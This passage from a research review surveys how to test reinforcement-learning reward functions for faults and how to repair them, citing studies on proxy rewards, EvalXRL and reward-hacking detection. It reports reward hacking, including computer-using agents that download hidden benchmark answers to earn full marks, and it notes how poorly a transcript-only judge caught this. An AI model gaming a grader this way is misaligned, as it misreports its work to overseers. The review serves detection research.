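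Wrong scope most often leads to ties. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that measures speed only on its highways, so that congestion moves to local streets. If the tester clears a jam on a local street without affecting the highway, the proxy gives both versions the same return. If clearing it sends more cars onto the highway and slows the traffic there, the proxy gives the version with the jam a higher return.

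| Fault | The correction has no measured cost | The correction has a measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight too small | Correct ranking, so a miss | Inversion if the cost is in the right range |
| Missing concern | Tie | Inversion |
| Misleading substitute | Inversion if the two measures disagree | Inversion if the two measures disagree |
| Scope too narrow | Tie | Inversion |

A trial that counts only inversions would therefore record many missing concerns and narrow scopes as undetected. Before the trial, the tester should decide whether a tie on a fault pair counts as a report, and apply the same rule to the sound functions.

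### Do pairs help someone understand a reward?

Even when a pair contains evidence of a fault, the reader still has to notice it. Wehner and colleagues examined part of this problem with the pairs from their simulated burning building, using a neural network as a stand-in for a human reader. The network received 46 hand-made features of each run, such as the time spent using an item. They trained it on 800 pairs and their average rewards to predict the reward of each run and the difference in reward between the two runs. They then tested it on 600 new pairs from all three of their methods for generating pairs.

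The tree search produced the most informative pairs. Networks trained on its pairs predicted rewards significantly better than those trained on pairs from Deviate and Continue, and random pairs were much worse than both. But no correlation between the predicted and the actual rewards was above 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36 percent of the variation in the rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few pairs, that the features lost information, or that the pairs didn't cover enough situations. The reward function was also noisy and often gave different rewards to situations that looked alike.

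They also tried 30 sets of weights for their six quality criteria. A large difference in reward between the two runs was most strongly connected with how much the network learned. Choosing pairs by their scores therefore helps a tester explain a reward function, but it distorts the inversion rate. The tester can keep a random sample to estimate the rate and a second set with large differences in reward to show people how the function behaves.

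The experiment covered one learned reward function in one small world, with no planted fault and no human readers. It also measured how well rewards could be predicted, which is different from finding mistakes. Someone could learn that a function rewards circling and predict its rewards perfectly without realising that circling is unwanted. A person who predicts most rewards badly could still spot the one loophole that matters.

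Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure something closer to this. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, would plant a fault in an agent's training code or environment and ask a language model to repair the agent with the help of one explanation method. So far it is a design without results. Each trial would work as follows:

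1. The language model receives the broken agent, its source code and tools for one explanation method.
2. It uses the method as often as it likes within a budget, forms guesses about the fault and tests them.
3. It submits a repaired agent.
4. A separate copy of the environment, which the model can't alter, scores the repaired agent between 0 and 1.

In one control, the model gets no explanation method, and in the other, it gets a plain description of the fault. The first control matters because explanations often add nothing. Rachum and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which none of the explanation methods did better than no explanation.

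Their list of faults would also suit a trial of reward functions, because only some of them are in the reward. On a 6 × 6 grid with a large treasure worth 10 and small ones worth 1, one fault clips the rewards so that both kinds are worth the same. Going to the nearest small treasure and going to the large one would then produce a tie. Another fault lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. With a small treasure two steps away and the large one five steps away, the first treasure collected is worth:

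| Discount factor | Small treasure | Large treasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 9.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The reward function is the same in both rows. A tester will report an inversion with the training discount but not with the task's discount, so the key has to specify which one applies. Two other faults do not change the reward function: a temperature sensor in a data centre reads 5 °C too high, and an agent trained on summer weather has to work in winter. The agents may behave badly, but a sound test should find nothing wrong with their rewards. These cases would make good negative controls because the bad behaviour is visible and may tempt a tester to blame the reward.

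There is some evidence that altered examples help people find faults. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with an agent that played Space Invaders but couldn't see its own ship's position. After non-experts looked at counterfactual game states, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 percent. That flaw was in what the agent could see, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find a fault in a reward function as easily.

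### Repairing a reward from the pairs it ranks wrongly

A repair gives another way to check what a comparison has found. If changing the reward in response to wrongly ranked pairs raises the true return, the pairs contained useful information about the fault. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this automatically. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction g for each step:

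repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

The method also needs a reference policy, which could be an older controller or a policy that copies a few human examples. It needn't be very good. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Sample runs from this policy and from the reference policy, and pair them.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better, and add the answers to those from earlier rounds.
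4. Fit g so that the repaired returns agree with the answers.

There are usually many ways to fit g. Take the circling car, which earned 15, and suppose that the reference run was the corrected drive, which earned 11. To reverse the order, g could subtract more than 4 from the circling run or add more than 4 to the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour the subtraction, because most reward hacking comes from paying too much for something bad. They minimise:

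preference error + λ₁ · mean[g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(τ better)²]

Here g(τ) is the total correction along a run. The first mean covers pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, and discourages any correction to those pairs. The second covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and discourages correction to the better run, so most of the correction falls on the worse one. Both λ values shrink over the rounds, in case the proxy's mistake was to give too little reward for something good.

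For this version, they guarantee that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true expected return is at least that of the reference policy. The reasoning uses regret, the expected return that a run's decisions lose. A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward has zero regret under it, the lowest any run can have. The repaired reward must agree with every answer, so no answer can have favoured a reference run over one of the trained policy's runs.

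This requires strong assumptions. People must judge whole runs by regret and never make a mistake, the data must include every possible pair of runs, and training must find the best policy. A separate theorem limits the total regret over many rounds, but it applies to a version with extra exploration, and the experiments didn't use that version.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, Covid and insulin tasks and on a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid world, all the tomatoes look watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler, so an agent trained on the proxy never waters them all. They scaled the true return so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1. Policies trained on the repaired reward scored above 0 in all four tasks. After the first round of answers, no competing method did significantly better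 than the repair, and in every task except traffic the repair did significantly better than each competitor in at least one round.

Each average covers only three random seeds, and the answers came from a program that used the true reward and made some random errors. Training for longer on the repaired reward maintained or improved performance in the traffic and Covid tasks, but eventually made it worse in the insulin task.

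These results support learning from inversions in general, but not minimal corrections in particular. A run from the trained policy and one from the reference policy may differ at almost every step, so the method needs many pairs to identify which steps to penalise. The two runs in a corrected pair share most of their steps, so the method might need fewer answers, but the two kinds of pair have not been compared.

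Anyone who reuses these tasks in a trial should also read the code, because published descriptions of a proxy can conflict. Pan and colleagues describe the insulin proxy as counting the patient's health but ignoring the cost of treatment, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a proxy that saves money at the expense of the patient's health. An answer key based on the wrong description would make correct verdicts look like errors.

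### When the labels are unreliable

The trials so far assume that the key is right. With planted faults it usually is, but the faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A tester who prefers natural faults needs someone to label them, and mistakes in the labels then look like mistakes in the test. If a perfect test faces labels that are wrong 10 percent of the time, it will appear to be only 90 percent accurate. If the test is right 85 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, the two will agree in

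0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

of cases. Some of this agreement comes from cases where both are wrong.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) show how unreliable labels can be when they come only from an agent's transcript. They collected 456 runs of computer-using agents from three public benchmarks. Three people reviewed each run, and the final labels marked 314 as reward hacking. In one task, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. Some agents solved it from the records, while others downloaded the hidden answers from a public website. Both kinds of run got full marks, and the submitted files alone didn't show where the answers had come from.

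To test automatic labelling, Zheng and colleagues prepared 144 cases, some honest and some with a deliberate exploit. A language model that saw the task, the transcript and the score was right about 36 percent of the time. Since the question was whether the agent had cheated, yes or no, that is worse than tossing a coin. Their own system also records what happens outside the transcript, such as which files reach the grader and where the reward comes from:

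| Type of run | Called exploit | Not called exploit | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (84) | 3 | 71 | 10 |
| Exploit (60) | 50 | 2 | 8 |

It was right in 121 of the 126 cases where it gave a verdict, or 96 percent. If the 18 cases without a verdict count as failures, the figure is 84 percent. Zheng and colleagues had chosen tasks where reading the task files wasn't enough to answer the question, so transcripts may be more informative elsewhere. The result is still a good reason for a trial of reward functions to label runs from the simulator's records, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawers.

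The closest thing to a measured hit rate for a test based on edits comes from Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Their test changes features that shouldn't affect the score, such as formatting, and checks that the meaning has stayed the same. A score that depends mostly on such features suggests that the agent is exploiting the evaluator. They compared the verdicts with human labels and report these results:

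| Data | Labelled cases | Reports that were right | Hacking found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 15 environments | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models, four tasks | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |

These verdicts concern individual runs and answers, not reward functions, and the edits resemble neutral pairs more than corrections of a fault. The first percentage also depends on how common hacking was. Experts found hacking in 21.3 percent of the reinforcement-learning runs, which implies that the detector had a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent. If only 2 percent of runs involved hacking, 21 percent of the same detector's reports would be correct.

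The paper's first version, from July 2025, gives the same two percentages for the same number of runs but attributes them to a combination of six detectors, each for a different kind of reward hacking. The revised version, from January 2026, attributes them to the stress test. Two different methods are unlikely to give results that match to a tenth of a percentage point, so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from the edits.

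The first version also used agreement among its own detectors to label another 13,091 runs. Shihab and colleagues left these out of the accuracy figures because including them would have compared the detectors with their own output. A trial of minimal corrections would have the same problem if the key listed a reward function as faulty because one of its pairs had shown an inversion.
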